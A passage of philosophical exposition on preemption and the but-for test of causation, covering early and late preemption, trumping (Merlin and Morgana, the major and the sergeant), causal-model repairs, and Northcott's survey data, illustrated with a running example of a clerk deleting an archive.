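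Taken strictly, however, it would also rule out Suzy's throw as a cause. The modified definition counts her throw as a cause only because of a situation in which Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and Billy's rock still fails to hit, which breaks the equation for B. A defender can reply that people often miss when throwing rocks, while scheduled jobs don't vanish between servers. That distinction is reasonable, but it comes from our knowledge of rocks and servers, not from the equations.

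### Does the repair describe an impossible situation?

Andreas and Günther object that if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's accurate rock would have had to hit. Holding fixed that it did not hit therefore seems to describe something causally impossible. They compare this with the boulder case, where applying the same method means supposing that the boulder never broke loose but was still rolling towards the hiker. Hitchcock called that reasoning "correct, but bizarre". Andreas and Günther ask why we should accept one supposition and reject the other.

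The charge of impossibility is not decisive by itself. A gust of wind could have made Billy miss, and a crash at midnight could have stopped the job. The but-for test and Lewis's chain also rely on overrides of this kind. The comparison with the boulder is harder to answer. A defender has to explain why one override is acceptable and the other is not, and the appeal to normality only partly explains the difference.

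The objection also shows that holding B fixed changes the question. Without Suzy's throw, Billy would still have broken the bottle. When we hold B fixed, we ask whether her throw broke the bottle by the route it actually took.

### Evidence that the backup failed

Suzy's throw counts as a cause, and Billy's does not, only because the model includes P and B. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) calls the version without them "naive". That version has a single equation for the bottle, "H = X or Y", which is also the equation for a tie, so no definition that uses only that model can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

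We could try to fix this by giving H three values: the bottle stays whole, shatters because of Suzy's rock, or shatters because of Billy's. That gives the right verdict, but Halpern says it "borders on cheating", because we would have to know which rock caused the shattering before we could assign the value. P and B are better because they represent which rock hit the bottle, which an onlooker could see without a theory of causation.

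According to Halpern and Hitchcock, arguing that one event and not another was the cause in a case of preemption requires a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. They compare this with evidence in court, where a lawyer might use the fact that the bullet entered from the left to show that one gunman and not another killed the victim. In the archive example, the evidence could be a log that records a deletion at 23:59 under the clerk's name, followed by an error from the job because it found no files.

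It may still seem that the equation "B = Y and not P" assumes that Suzy wins. We can avoid this by including times. Let X now be the clerk's command and Y the scheduled job. Let H₁ be 1 if the archive is gone by 23:59, and H₂ be 1 if it is gone just after midnight. B is 1 if the job deletes the files. Then:

H₁ = X

B = Y and not H₁

H₂ = H₁ or B

Here the harm itself blocks the backup, and we do not need a separate variable for whether the clerk's command deleted the files. If we hold B at 0 and take away the command, H₂ becomes 0, so the clerk is a cause of the archive being gone after midnight. If we take away the job instead, H₂ stays at 1 whatever we hold fixed. *Causes and Explanations* reports that Pearl obtained a similar result with a model that includes times, in which the first throw is the cause even though the model does not specify whose rock hit.

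The modeler still has a lot of freedom. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, says finding an appropriate model is "more a matter of art than science". But some choices are mistakes. If one variable is 1 when Suzy's rock hits and 0 when Billy's does, the model cannot represent both rocks missing, and Halpern and Hitchcock show that Suzy's throw then no longer qualifies as a cause.

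Other choices are harder to fault. Take the two clerks of equal rank, whose orders the system carries out together. Let C₁ and C₂ be their orders, so that the loss occurs if C₁ or C₂ is 1. The second clerk's lawyer proposes an extra variable, S, for the second order's deleting the archive on its own:

S = C₂ and not C₁

H = C₁ or S

For every combination of orders, this model predicts the same loss as before. But in the actual case S is 0. If we hold S at 0, removing the first clerk's order saves the archive, but removing the second clerk's order changes nothing. The first clerk is now the only cause, and the second is not part of any cause. The first clerk's lawyer can reverse this result by adding a matching variable.

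Halpern discusses a model of this kind for a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match start together. He defends the result because including only that variable shows that we care only about whether the lightning was responsible. This may be fine for a study of lightning, but it's a bad way to decide which clerk has to pay. As a partial check, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest seeing whether a verdict stays the same when we add more variables. This one changes, because each clerk counts as a cause once we add variables for all three ways the deletion could happen (by the first order alone, by the second alone, or by both).

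In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) proposes a stricter requirement, the *principle of presumption*. We may treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. He argues that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate it.

In Dyrkolbotn's example, one full dose of a poison is enough to kill Bob. Jane gives him half a dose, Julie gives him a full dose, and he dies. If Julie could have given nothing, half a dose or a full dose, the modified definition counts only Julie as a cause, because Bob would have lived if she had given nothing. But if her only options were half a dose and a full dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had given less, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Jane's act and the amount of poison in Bob's body are the same in both cases. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason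 why Jane's being part of the cause should depend on an option that Julie did not take.

Someone could reply that Jane's half-dose was never needed, so she was not a cause in either case. Dyrkolbotn accepts that people can dispute his verdict, which relies on counting any contribution to an outcome as a cause. But the demand for evidence is plausible even without that view of causation. Billy can meet it, because his rock landed beyond the broken bottle without touching it. The second clerk would need more than the addition of S to a model, such as a log entry showing that the system had already deleted the files when it reached his order.

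## Trumping: both processes run their course and only one counts

Only Suzy's rock hit the bottle, so an onlooker could see why she broke it and Billy did not. In *Trumping Preemption*, Schaffer (2000) described cases in which no such difference separates the cause from the backup. In one, a law of magic makes the first spell of each day come true at midnight. At noon Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog, and at 6 p.m. Morgana casts a spell to do the same. Nobody casts any other spells that day, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer says that Merlin's spell caused this and Morgana's did not, because the law gives effect only to the first spell.

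Schaffer's other case could happen in our own world. A major and a sergeant stand in front of a corporal and shout "Charge!" at the same time, and the corporal charges. Orders from a higher rank trump those from a lower one, so Schaffer counts the major's order as the cause and the sergeant's as a backup. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, credit this example to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In the trumping version of the archive example, the higher-ranking clerk corresponds to the major and the scheduled job to the sergeant.

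Merlin's spell and the major's order fail the but-for test, just as the clerk's command did. Without Merlin's spell, Morgana's would have been the first of the day, and without the major's order, the corporal would have obeyed the sergeant.

Lewis had long believed that preemption always works by *cutting*, meaning that something stops the backup's process before it reaches the effect. He then realised from Schaffer's cases that a general theory of preemption could not assume that part of the backup's process is missing, although most repairs to the but-for test make this assumption.

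### Why the earlier repairs fail

Lewis's chain requires an intermediate event on which the effect depends. Suppose the major's shout had died away before it reached the corporal. The corporal would still have heard the sergeant and charged, so the charge does not depend on the major's shout travelling through the air. The spells are an even harder case for the chain, because Lewis stipulates that nothing happens between the casting of a spell and its effect at midnight.

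Without Merlin, Morgana's spell would have produced the same frog at the same midnight, whereas Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment late. So treating a later or slightly different harm as a different harm doesn't help here, however precisely we describe the change.

We also can't hold fixed that the backup process never finished, as we can when Billy's rock fails to hit the bottle, because the sergeant's order reached the corporal, who heard and understood it. We could hold fixed that the corporal did not act *on* the sergeant's order, and then the charge would depend on the major's. But to use that fact, we would already have to know which order was the cause.

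The quasi-dependence test, which uses an exact copy of the process with no rival present, fails in the opposite way, by counting too many causes. A sergeant who shouts alone makes the corporal charge. If the sergeant's order ran its full course in the original case, it matches that copy, so he counts as a cause along with the major. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Lewis needed only the possibility that the sergeant's order runs its full course, and did not claim that real orders do.

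### Two equations with the same truth table

Let X be 1 if the major orders the charge, Y be 1 if the sergeant does, and H be 1 if the corporal charges. Andreas and Günther write the case in one equation:

H = X or (Y and not X)

The corporal charges if the major orders it, or if the sergeant orders it and the major does not. If the two officers had equal authority, the equation would be the one for a tie:

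H = X or Y

| X | Y | Y and not X | X or (Y and not X) | X or Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical because the words "and not X" could make a difference only when both officers give the order, and in that case H is already 1 because of X. Any intervention on X or Y will therefore produce the same result in both models.

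Any test that uses only these values must therefore treat the major and the sergeant like two officers of equal rank. Under Halpern's modified definition, each order is part of a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, which let us suppose that the other officer was silent, each order is a cause. Under Yablo's test, neither is a cause. These verdicts are all defensible for a tie, but none singles out the major.

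The simplest model of Suzy and Billy had the same defect, and we fixed it by adding variables that record which rock hit the bottle. Here an onlooker would see two officers shout and a corporal charge, and it is much less clear what other variables we could add.

### Adding other possible orders

Halpern and Hitchcock point out that if "march" is the only order anybody can give, a model cannot express the principle that soldiers obey the major when orders conflict, because orders never conflict. They therefore add a third value for each officer, representing some other order. If that order is "Halt!", the corporal's response to each combination is as follows:

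| | Sergeant: "Charge!" | Sergeant: "Halt!" | Sergeant silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Major: "Charge!"** | charges | charges | charges |
| **Major: "Halt!"** | stays | stays | stays |
| **Major silent** | charges | stays | stays |

The two officers are no longer interchangeable. When the major shouts "Charge!", the corporal charges whatever the sergeant does, but when the sergeant shouts it, the corporal charges unless the major shouts "Halt!"

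*What caused what? (2017)* compares how several definitions of causation handle a model of this kind. Under Halpern's modified definition, only the major's order is a cause. The charge would not have happened if he had ordered a halt, and with his actual order held fixed, no change to the sergeant's order makes a difference. Under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, the sergeant's order is also a cause, because we can suppose that the major was silent, in which case the charge depends on the sergeant.

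So the modified definition gives the verdict Schaffer wanted without any new variable. The model gets this result by replacing the major's order with the opposite order. The but-for test removes the order instead, and it can't give the same verdict because the corporal would still have charged.

This replacement also counts failures to prevent an event as causes of it. Suppose the major says nothing and the sergeant orders the charge. If the major had shouted "Halt!", the corporal would have stayed where he was, so under the modified definition the major's silence is a cause of the charge. In the archive example, a clerk who did nothing while the job ran would count as a cause of the loss if she could have entered a command to keep the files. Perhaps she should have entered it, but we wanted a test that distinguishes deleting the archive from failing to protect it, and this one counts both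 as causes of the loss.

Andreas and Günther object that the original story mentions no order except "Charge!", and they ask how anyone decides which other orders to include. Halpern and Pearl let the officers order a retreat, while the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has them order the soldiers to stay put. Schaffer's story makes clear what would have happened if the major had not ordered an advance, but Andreas and Günther also object that this is unclear in Gallow's model, where the major might have been silent or ordered the soldiers to stay.

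### Lewis's influence

Lewis's last theory of causation also relies on what would have happened if the major had given a different order, but it does not need a model with a fixed list of orders. He first presented it in lectures in 1999. Its central notion is an *alteration* of an event, which is a version of the event that happens at a slightly different time or in a slightly different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the definition in two steps:

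1. Event C *influences* event E if there is a substantial range of alterations of C, none of them too distant from what actually happened, such that different alterations of C would have led to different alterations of E.
2. C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E.

To apply this, we vary one order and hold the other fixed. If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the corporal would have taken cover. If the sergeant had shouted it instead, the corporal would still have charged. The major's order therefore influences the corporal's action and the sergeant's does not. Likewise, if the clerk had told the system to delete half the archive, the client would have lost half of it, but the same change to the job's command would have made no difference.

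The theory also applies to late preemption. A lighter rock from Suzy would have broken the bottle differently, while a lighter rock from Billy would still have arrived after the bottle was broken. Lewis had hoped for one solution to every kind of preemption, and influence comes closer to this than his chain of dependence did.

Lewis's account depends heavily on which alterations count as "too distant". As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, if the sergeant had shouted a different order before the major spoke, the soldiers would have obeyed it. Similarly, Billy could have influenced the shattering by throwing before Suzy. Lewis must exclude these alterations as too distant while allowing similar alterations of the major's order and Suzy's throw.

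The spells make this harder. Suppose Morgana casts hers at one minute past noon instead of at six. If she had cast it two minutes earlier and chosen a newt instead of a frog, the prince would have become a newt. A two-minute shift is not a distant alteration by any ordinary measure, so Morgana's spell seems to influence what happens at midnight. Yet Merlin's spell is still the first of the day, so under the law only his takes effect.

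Lewis's influence theory also implies that too many events are causes, a problem that John Collins and Igal Kvart both raised. Bennett's December rain and the technician who delayed the deletion count as causes, as they did when we treated a later harm as a different harm. Lewis had rejected that repair because of such results, so it is surprising that his own final theory has them too.

### Whether the sergeant's order is effective

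Halpern and Pearl did not entirely share Schaffer's judgment. In *Causes and Explanations*, they say the most obvious model of the story makes both orders causes, which seems reasonable to them. But they also show that adding a variable for the sergeant's "effective" order can yield Schaffer's verdict. The effective order is whatever the sergeant shouts if the major is silent, and nothing if the major gives any order. The corporal then follows the major if the major has spoken, and otherwise follows the sergeant's effective order.

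With "Charge!" as the only possible order, we can write B for the sergeant's order being effective:

B = Y and not X

H = X or B

These are the equations for the two assassins, without the variable for the first assassin's bullet. The added variable turns trumping into early preemption, because the major's order makes the sergeant's ineffective, just as the first assassin's shot made her partner hold his fire. The repairs for early preemption therefore work here. If we hold B at its actual value of 0 and take away the major's order, nobody charges, so the major is a cause. Taking away the sergeant's order makes no difference whichever facts we hold fixed, so the sergeant is not a cause.

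The earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions now exclude the sergeant as well. To show that his order mattered, we would have to suppose that the major was silent. But those definitions also require the charge to occur when we reset B to 0, and the corporal doesn't charge if the major is silent and B is 0. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, observes that Halpern and Pearl take the trouble to show this change of verdict even though they didn't consider the original verdict a problem.

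But the second clerk's lawyer used the same device to blame the first clerk for a loss that both clerks caused together. If that was a trick when the clerks had equal rank, we need a reason to think it is legitimate here.

Halpern and Pearl find the reason in how the corporal decides. They argue that the story is ambiguous, and that different models describe different ways he might respond to the shouting:

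- He may respond to the two orders in a single step, in which case both are causes.
- He may first check whether the major has spoken and, if so, ignore the sergeant. The major's order is then the only cause.
- He may first check whether the orders conflict and, if they don't, attend only to the sergeant, perhaps because the sergeant's accent is easier to follow. In that case, the sergeant's order is the cause.

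The last possibility exposes a gap in the original story. In Lewis's version, the soldiers know that they must obey the superior officer if the orders conflict. The orders don't conflict, so the rule doesn't settle whose order they follow. Likewise, an archive system that obeys the higher-ranking user when commands conflict might merge two identical commands and carry out the result. The clerk's rank would then have played no part in the loss, and the case would be a tie.

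Andreas and Günther object that the added variable represents the sergeant's order being ineffective, which the story never mentions. According to Halpern and Pearl, Schaffer also seems to want to disallow this model, or at least to allow for other ways trumping might work. They reply that their framework can't represent trumping until someone says how it happens. That demand is fair when the question is who caused harm, because if we want to blame the clerk and clear whoever scheduled the job, we should be able to say what the system did with the job's command.

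### INUS conditions

Andreas and Günther try to distinguish the major from the sergeant using only the orders in the story. They begin with J. L. Mackie's 1965 theory of causation. In his example, a short circuit causes a house fire. The short circuit alone is not enough to burn the house down, because there must also be something flammable nearby and no sprinkler to put the fire out. Together these conditions are sufficient, but without the short circuit the others would not be. They are not necessary, since the house could have burned down in some other way. Mackie called the short circuit an *INUS condition*, meaning an *i*nsufficient but *n*on-redundant part of an *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient condition. On his account, a cause is at least an INUS condition, and every other part of the sufficient condition must also be present.

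The equation "H = X or (Y and not X)" lists two sufficient conditions for the charge. The first is the major's order, which he gave. The second is the sergeant's order combined with the major's silence, and it was not met because the major was not silent. Andreas and Günther conclude that the major's order is a cause and the sergeant's is not, because the sergeant's order is part of only the unmet condition. In a tie, the equation lists "X" and "Y" as separate sufficient conditions. Both are met, so both orders are causes. Andreas and Günther know of no counterfactual theory that gives the right verdict on the major and the sergeant without adding variables or values.

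But this result conflicts with the truth table. Mackie's definition requires every part of a sufficient condition to be non-redundant, and "not X" is redundant because if the sergeant orders the charge, the corporal charges whether or not the major speaks. Without "not X", the sergeant's order is a sufficient condition by itself, and he did give the order, so he is a cause. Lewis had made a similar objection to the simplest theories of this type. He argued that in cases of preemption, the backup also belongs to a minimal set of conditions sufficient for the effect, so these theories count it as a cause.

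To avoid this, a defender of the INUS solution must say that the way we write the equation matters, and that "X or (Y and not X)" contains information that "X or Y" leaves out. Andreas and Günther trace their rivals' failure to reading the equations purely semantically, considering only when each side is true. They suggest that a *hyperintensional* reading, which can distinguish logically equivalent formulas, might help those rivals.

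On Andreas and Günther's (2022) own analysis, C causes E only if both occur and some causal model leaves open whether E occurs but implies that E will occur if C does. This avoids asking what would have happened without C, the question that usually makes the but-for test fail in cases of preemption. By itself, though, the condition does not rule out the sergeant's order as a cause. If we know nothing about the major and learn that the sergeant has ordered the charge, we can infer that the corporal will charge. Andreas and Günther also require an active path from the cause to the effect. In the equation as they write it, the sergeant's order could lead to the charge only through "Y and not X", which was false, so that path was not active.

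So the written form of the equation has to represent something real, such as the corporal acting on the sergeant's orders only when the major is silent. Halpern and Pearl recorded the same information in their extra variable. Andreas and Günther need one variable fewer, but they still need to know how the corporal decides, and Schaffer's story doesn't include that.

### Does the backup really run to completion?

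Schaffer argued that trumping is a distinct kind of preemption. Morgana's spell runs to completion, so the case is neither early nor late preemption. It is also not overdetermination, because only Merlin's spell is the cause.

Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, objects that philosophers have used "completion" for several different things. She separates them as follows:

- A process has *continuity completion* if an unbroken series of actual events leads from its beginning to the effect, each one causing the next.
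- It has *spatiotemporal completion* if its stages adjoin one another in space and time, all the way to the effect.
- It has *relational completion* if it could have brought about the effect at any point in the main process's course, had that process failed. One form of this is *dependent completion*, where the backup monitors the main process and is ready to take over. Her example is a remote-controlled rock lying on the ground, which would leap up and break the window if a thrown rock did not.
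- It has *timely completion* if it ends exactly when the effect occurs, and *late completion* if it ends afterwards, as the flight of Billy's rock did.

On this scheme, early preemption involves one complete and one incomplete process. Late preemption involves one timely and one late process, and overdetermination involves two timely processes. Trumping would need a process that is sufficient for the effect and reaches it on time, but still does not cause it. Bernstein calls this *non-causal timely completion* and doubts that it exists.

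She replaces the magic with a safe. At midnight, the safe responds to the first lock command of the day. Remote control A sends a lock command at six in the morning, remote control B sends another at noon, and at midnight the safe locks. (The example is also awkward for Lewis's notion of influence. If command A had come at seven instead of six, the safe would have locked in the same way at midnight, so as long as it remains a lock command it has no obvious influence on the result.)

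The safe could work in two ways. In the first, it settles on command A at six in the morning. Command B can still arrive at noon, but it is inactive from the start and has only dependent completion, meaning that it would take over if A somehow failed. Bernstein argues that this is an unusual case of early preemption, since A has disabled B long before the safe locks. She makes this clearer by reversing the rule, so that the safe obeys the last command of the day and accepts no more than two. Command A is then fully active from six until noon, when command B clearly cuts it off by disabling it.

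Alternatively, the safe might store both commands and compare the times at midnight. Both processes now reach the safe, and either would have been enough to lock it. If the extra command changed the locking, for example by making the safe beep, both commands would be needed to explain exactly what happened, and they would be joint causes. So we have to suppose that the safe locks in the same way whether it receives one command or two. But then command B makes no difference because of how the safe works, not because of anything about B. Up to midnight the two processes are alike, and Bernstein concludes that this is a form of overdetermination.

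She finds the same choice in Schaffer's military case. If the soldiers can see the major, they know before anyone shouts that they will follow him, so the sergeant's order is inactive from the start and this is another case of early preemption. If both officers are out of sight and the soldiers decide only after hearing both orders, the case resembles the safe whose response is settled at midnight.

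### Overdetermination with unequal causes

According to Bernstein, Hitchcock (2011) and Paul and Hall (2013) had already argued that trumping is just overdetermination. She agrees about its general structure but thinks they leave out a real difference. In her example, a course has one free place. Suzy requests it at six in the morning and Billy at noon, and at midnight the registrar's computer compares the times and admits Suzy. It would be odd to say that Billy's request played the same part as Suzy's in filling the place. Bernstein thinks it would also be odd to call his request irrelevant, because it reached the computer and would have filled the place at the same moment if Suzy had not applied.

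Bernstein calls this *asymmetric overdetermination*. The trumped event belongs to a process that reaches the effect on time, and it would have brought about the effect in exactly the same way if the mechanism had not blocked its contribution at the end. Suzy's request actually contributes to filling the place, while Billy's contributes only counterfactually, but Bernstein still counts his as a "funny sort of cause". She insists that she is not just renaming trumping, because Schaffer holds that the trumped event is not a cause at all.

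She treats these cases as overdetermination partly because they would plainly be overdetermination if the mechanism broke down. If the registrar's computer failed to check the times, either request would be enough. But this seems to me a weak argument about what happened when the computer did check. If Suzy's rock had slowed down and hit the bottle at the same time as Billy's, they would have broken it together, but that doesn't make Billy a cause when Suzy's rock arrives first.

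Bernstein also calls it absurd for a law of nature to give effect to one of two processes only after both are complete. This objection may be right about laws of nature, but it does not apply to the archive, because computers routinely compare timestamps and ranks.

Bernstein's treatment of the spells also has a gap. To read Schaffer's case as early preemption, she treats each spell as a process that unfolds between its casting and midnight, so that Merlin's spell can cut off Morgana's. Lewis stipulated that there is no such process. If nothing happens between six o'clock and midnight, Merlin's spell has nothing to cut off, and only the law distinguishes it from Morgana's. Bernstein replies that bare laws play no role in distinguishing the other kinds of redundant causation, and that it is easy to have no firm judgment about magic.

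Schaffer's claim that trumping is a distinct kind of preemption is therefore hard to support with examples. The spells are the purest example, but our judgments about them are the least reliable. We are much more confident about the major and the sergeant, but we can't rule out hidden cutting in that case. Lewis allowed that hearing the major might block the sergeant's order somewhere in the soldier's brain. He argued only that it might not, and that this was enough to make trumping without cutting possible.

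### The archive at midnight

For a computer, we can often find out. Suppose the system reads both commands at midnight, compares the users' ranks, discards the job's command and then deletes the files. Between the last two steps, the loss depends on the clerk's command, because nothing else is left to cause it. Lewis's chain of dependence therefore connects the clerk's command to the loss, and the case is early preemption on a very short timescale.

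If the system instead keeps the job's command in reserve and would carry it out if the clerk's failed, this is late preemption, because the backup could still delete the files until they are gone. If the system merges the two commands into a single instruction to delete, the case is a tie, because neither command is more of a cause than the other. Once we describe the software in enough detail, there may be no cases left that need a separate category of trumping.

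The classification matters most to whoever is behind the trumped command. Suppose a colleague scheduled the job:

| Classification | Is the clerk a cause? | Is the colleague a cause? | Would the loss have occurred without the clerk's command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early or late preemption | Yes | No | Yes |
| Symmetric overdetermination | Yes, or part of one | The same as the clerk | Yes |
| Asymmetric overdetermination | Yes | Yes, in a lesser sense | Yes |
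| Trumping as a distinct kind | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column is the same on every reading, so the clerk always fails the but-for test. How the system handled the job's command can determine whether the colleague shares the blame, but not whether the loss depended on the clerk.

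## Whether preemption refutes the but-for test

Most philosophers of causation think that preemption refutes the but-for test. Hall, in *2 concepts of causation*, observes that counterfactual theorists all accept that an event causes whatever depends on it, but very few still think that an effect must depend on each of its causes. He names one exception, David Coady, who argues that preemption never happens. Robert Northcott has also defended the but-for test, but he accepts that preemption happens and thinks we are wrong to call the preempting event a cause.

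### Coady's argument that there is no preemption

Coady (1999), in *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, defends the but-for test, which he calls the "naive" analysis of causation. Applied to Suzy's and Billy's rocks, his argument about late preemption goes like this:

1. Several events can happen in the same place at the same time and differ only in how much they could have varied. When the bottle breaks, there is a shattering that could have happened a little later and also a shattering that could only have happened at that moment.
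2. These two events have different causes. Without Suzy's throw, the first would still have occurred but the second would not.
3. "The shattering" can refer to either event, and the context settles which.
4. So "Did Suzy cause the shattering?" has no single answer. She caused the bottle to shatter when it did, and as early as it did, but she did not cause it to shatter at all.

Suzy's throw passes the but-for test if "the shattering" means an event that could only have happened at that moment. If it means an event that could have happened later, Coady treats the case as symmetric overdetermination, in which neither throw is a separate cause. No genuine cause fails the test on either reading.

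Coady takes the first and third steps from Lewis. In one of Lewis's examples, a singer performs with laryngitis. We can say that the performance should have been postponed, or that it should have been cancelled and replaced by a later one, and mean the same thing. Lewis concluded that there is no right answer about how much a performance could have varied and still been the same performance. Coady replies that there is more than one right answer, because there is more than one event.

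This is more flexible than treating every later harm as a different harm. It lets us say that the man who ate dinner before drinking poison died *when he did* because of the dinner, without implying that he *died* because of it. That seems sensible, but the same distinction applies to the clerk who deletes the archive at 23:59, a minute before the scheduled job would have. She caused the loss to happen at 23:59, but on Coady's view she did not cause the loss itself.

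Coady does not think this makes people wrong to say that the preempting event was the cause. He appeals to what Lewis called a rule of accommodation, by which we interpret people's words so that they come out true if possible. Someone who calls France hexagonal sets a low standard of precision, and someone who denies it sets a high one, so both speak truly. Likewise, anyone who says that Suzy broke the bottle is talking about the shattering that depended on her.

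The backup might also affect the exact time or manner of the harm. The philosopher Michael McDermott imagines two shots fired in quick succession. The noise of the second makes Jones twitch, so the first bullet hits a different part of his body and he dies at a substantially different time. McDermott thinks the first shot is clearly the only cause of death. Coady disagrees, saying that if the noise made Jones die substantially sooner, the second shot is at least as plausible a cause as the first.

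### Early preemption and trumping on Coady's view

Early preemption is harder for Coady because the harm may happen at exactly the same time with or without the preempting cause. He first looks for a difference in how the harm happens. A second assassin, for example, would have killed the dictator with a different bullet. So there is a death that could only have happened in the way it did, and that death depends on the first assassin.

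Coady sees that this does not cover every case. Suppose we ask what caused the victim's funeral, not what caused his death. The funeral could have been the same whichever assassin fired. The early version of the archive example has this problem too, because the files disappear at midnight either way.

Coady offers two replies. One is that some events have their actual history essentially, so a funeral with a different assassin in its past would have been a different funeral. The clerk's deletion of the archive would then be a different event from the job's deletion of it, even if the two were otherwise identical. This reply gives the right verdict but comes close to assuming it. If being done by the clerk is part of what makes the deletion the event it is, it follows logically that the deletion would not have occurred without her. Coady acknowledges that someone might reject the reply because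 the connection looks logical rather than causal.

Coady's other reply is that we may be mistaken about such cases. A different cause normally makes some difference to the effect, and we expect the same in the rare cases where it makes none. He finds it much less clear that we need to identify a cause of the funeral than a cause of the death. That may be so for funerals, but the client's loss at midnight is the harm itself rather than a later consequence of it, so we do need to identify its cause.

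For trumping, Coady turns from the effect to the cause. When Merlin turns the prince into a frog, two events occur together. One is his casting a spell, which could have been any spell, and the other is his casting a frog spell, which could not have been any other kind. If the frog spell had not occurred, Coady thinks Merlin would have cast a different spell, because that is a smaller change than casting none. The prince would then have become something else, so he became a frog because of Merlin's frog spell. If Morgana had cast a different spell, the prince would still have become a frog.

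Hartry Field, Coady's supervisor, raised the possibility that Merlin badly wanted a frog but was reluctant to cast spells. The smallest change might then be for Merlin to cast no spell, in which case Morgana's would have worked. Coady answers that we can treat Merlin's motives as essential to his spell too. But if we remove those motives by making Merlin slightly more reluctant, he still casts no spell and the prince still becomes a frog.

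The clerk's case raises the same difficulty, since we stipulated that she would otherwise have left the system alone. Somebody deciding whether she should have held back wants to know what would have happened if she had, and in that case the client would have lost the archive. This is so even if, as Coady could say, a slightly different command is closer to what happened than no command.

### Objections to Coady

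Collins and colleagues object to recognising so many overlapping events. One such event is a shattering that could have happened a few moments later, which depends on neither throw. They say it would be embarrassing for a theory of causation to imply that nothing caused it. They also point out a problem that arises even when Suzy throws alone. If "Suzy's throw" means a throw that could not have differed in any detail, while "the shattering" means one that could have differed a lot, the shattering does not depend on the throw, because a slightly different throw would also have broken the bottle. On this reading, it is false that Suzy broke the bottle, when it should be definitely true.

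The rule of accommodation answers the second objection, since we can choose the reading that makes the sentence true. It is less helpful in a dispute. The client's lawyer says that the clerk caused the loss, and the clerk's lawyer denies it. If we interpret each claim by choosing the events that make it true, both lawyers are right, and the court still has to decide whether the clerk must pay.

Andreas and Günther also think that Coady's defence fails. Coady classifies preemption as a tie when he allows the effect to vary, and one of their objections to the simple test concerns ties. If Suzy and Billy break a window together, each could truthfully deny in court having made a difference, yet it seems that each broke the window and should answer for it. A defender of the simple test might say that the two throws together were the cause, but Andreas and Günther ask whether Suzy's own throw is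 then a cause. The defender might instead say that the cause was the event of one or the other throw happening, but they ask where and when such an "either-or" event takes place. So Coady still has a problem to solve if he calls a case of preemption a tie.

Andreas and Günther go further and recommend replacing counterfactual accounts with their own "factual" one. Ackermans (2025) disputes this in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*. He argues that their theory is equivalent to a partly counterfactual one, and he offers a fully counterfactual theory that gives the same verdicts on their cases. If he is right, the failure of the but-for test is no reason to stop explaining causation by what would have happened otherwise.

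### Northcott's five cases

Northcott, in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, says that philosophers have considered too narrow a range of examples. He compares a standard case with four others:

- **Meteorites.** Two meteorite rocks happen to fall towards a window. The first shatters it just before the second would have.
- **Hotel Coupon.** A hotel gives each guest a coupon for a free drink. Fred returns his unused one, and the receptionist hands it to a new guest, who uses it. She had plenty of others to give him.
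- **Baseball Fielder.** A batter hits a ball in the direction of the moon. A fielder catches it. Otherwise, it would soon have fallen to the ground.
- **War.** A country called Big gives its neighbour Little an ultimatum, gets no reply and prepares to invade. Little invades first. Otherwise, Big would have started the war shortly afterwards.
- **Soccer.** John, a professional, needs one more goal to beat a 16-year-old. Thunder ends the match early, and under the rules John wins because he is far ahead. Otherwise, he would soon have won anyway.

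In an unpublished study from 2011, Northcott asked people how far they agreed that the preempting event was a cause, or in some cases that it enabled or prevented something. They answered on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), so 4 is neutral. The samples were of around 40 people. Northcott does not sort his cases into early and late preemption, but Lewis's distinction suggests the following classification:

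| Case | Proposed cause and effect | Pattern | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorites | First rock shatters window | Late | 2.24 |
| Hotel Coupon | Returned coupon enables free drink | Early | 5.59 |
| Baseball Fielder | Catch prevents ball reaching moon | Early | 5.80 |
| War | Little's attack causes war | Late | 5.02 |
| Soccer | Bad weather causes John's victory | Early, by a moment | 4.62 |

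All five means differed from 4 by a statistically significant amount. People tended to call the first meteorite a cause and to reject the other four events. Northcott describes all four rejections as far from neutral, but that overstates the result for Soccer, which had a mean of 4.62. He doesn't report how much people's answers varied, so we cannot tell whether that mean reflects mild doubt or a split between two firm opinions.

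None of the five cases involves trumping, so the study gives no evidence about whether people share Schaffer's judgment that the major's order caused the charge and the sergeant's did not. It also does not measure how people judge the backup, because participants judged only the preempting event.

The difference between early and late preemption does not explain the ratings, because Meteorites and War both involve late preemption and people judged them differently. Northcott also varied one feature of a story at a time. Changing from positive causation to prevention had the largest effect, almost 2.5 points on the scale. People were more likely to count the preempting event as a cause if it made physical contact with the thing affected, or if the question used "cause" instead of "enable". Describing the effect as designed or intended also made them more likely to do so, but this had the smallest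 influence.

Northcott calls this evidence preliminary. He says a 2010 study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo included some preemption cases but did not test for reversals of this kind. Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported in 2009 that norms affect which event people call a cause. Northcott notes that their experiments concerned a different problem, in which the effect depends on several events and people call only one of them the cause.

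### Whether the cases have the same structure

Northcott's argument depends on the five cases being alike in every respect that matters to causation, so that only the way they are told can explain why they are judged differently. In each case the effect would have occurred without the preempting event, and he argues that the relevant laws and physical processes are also similar. But some of the cases differ in ways his comparison leaves out.

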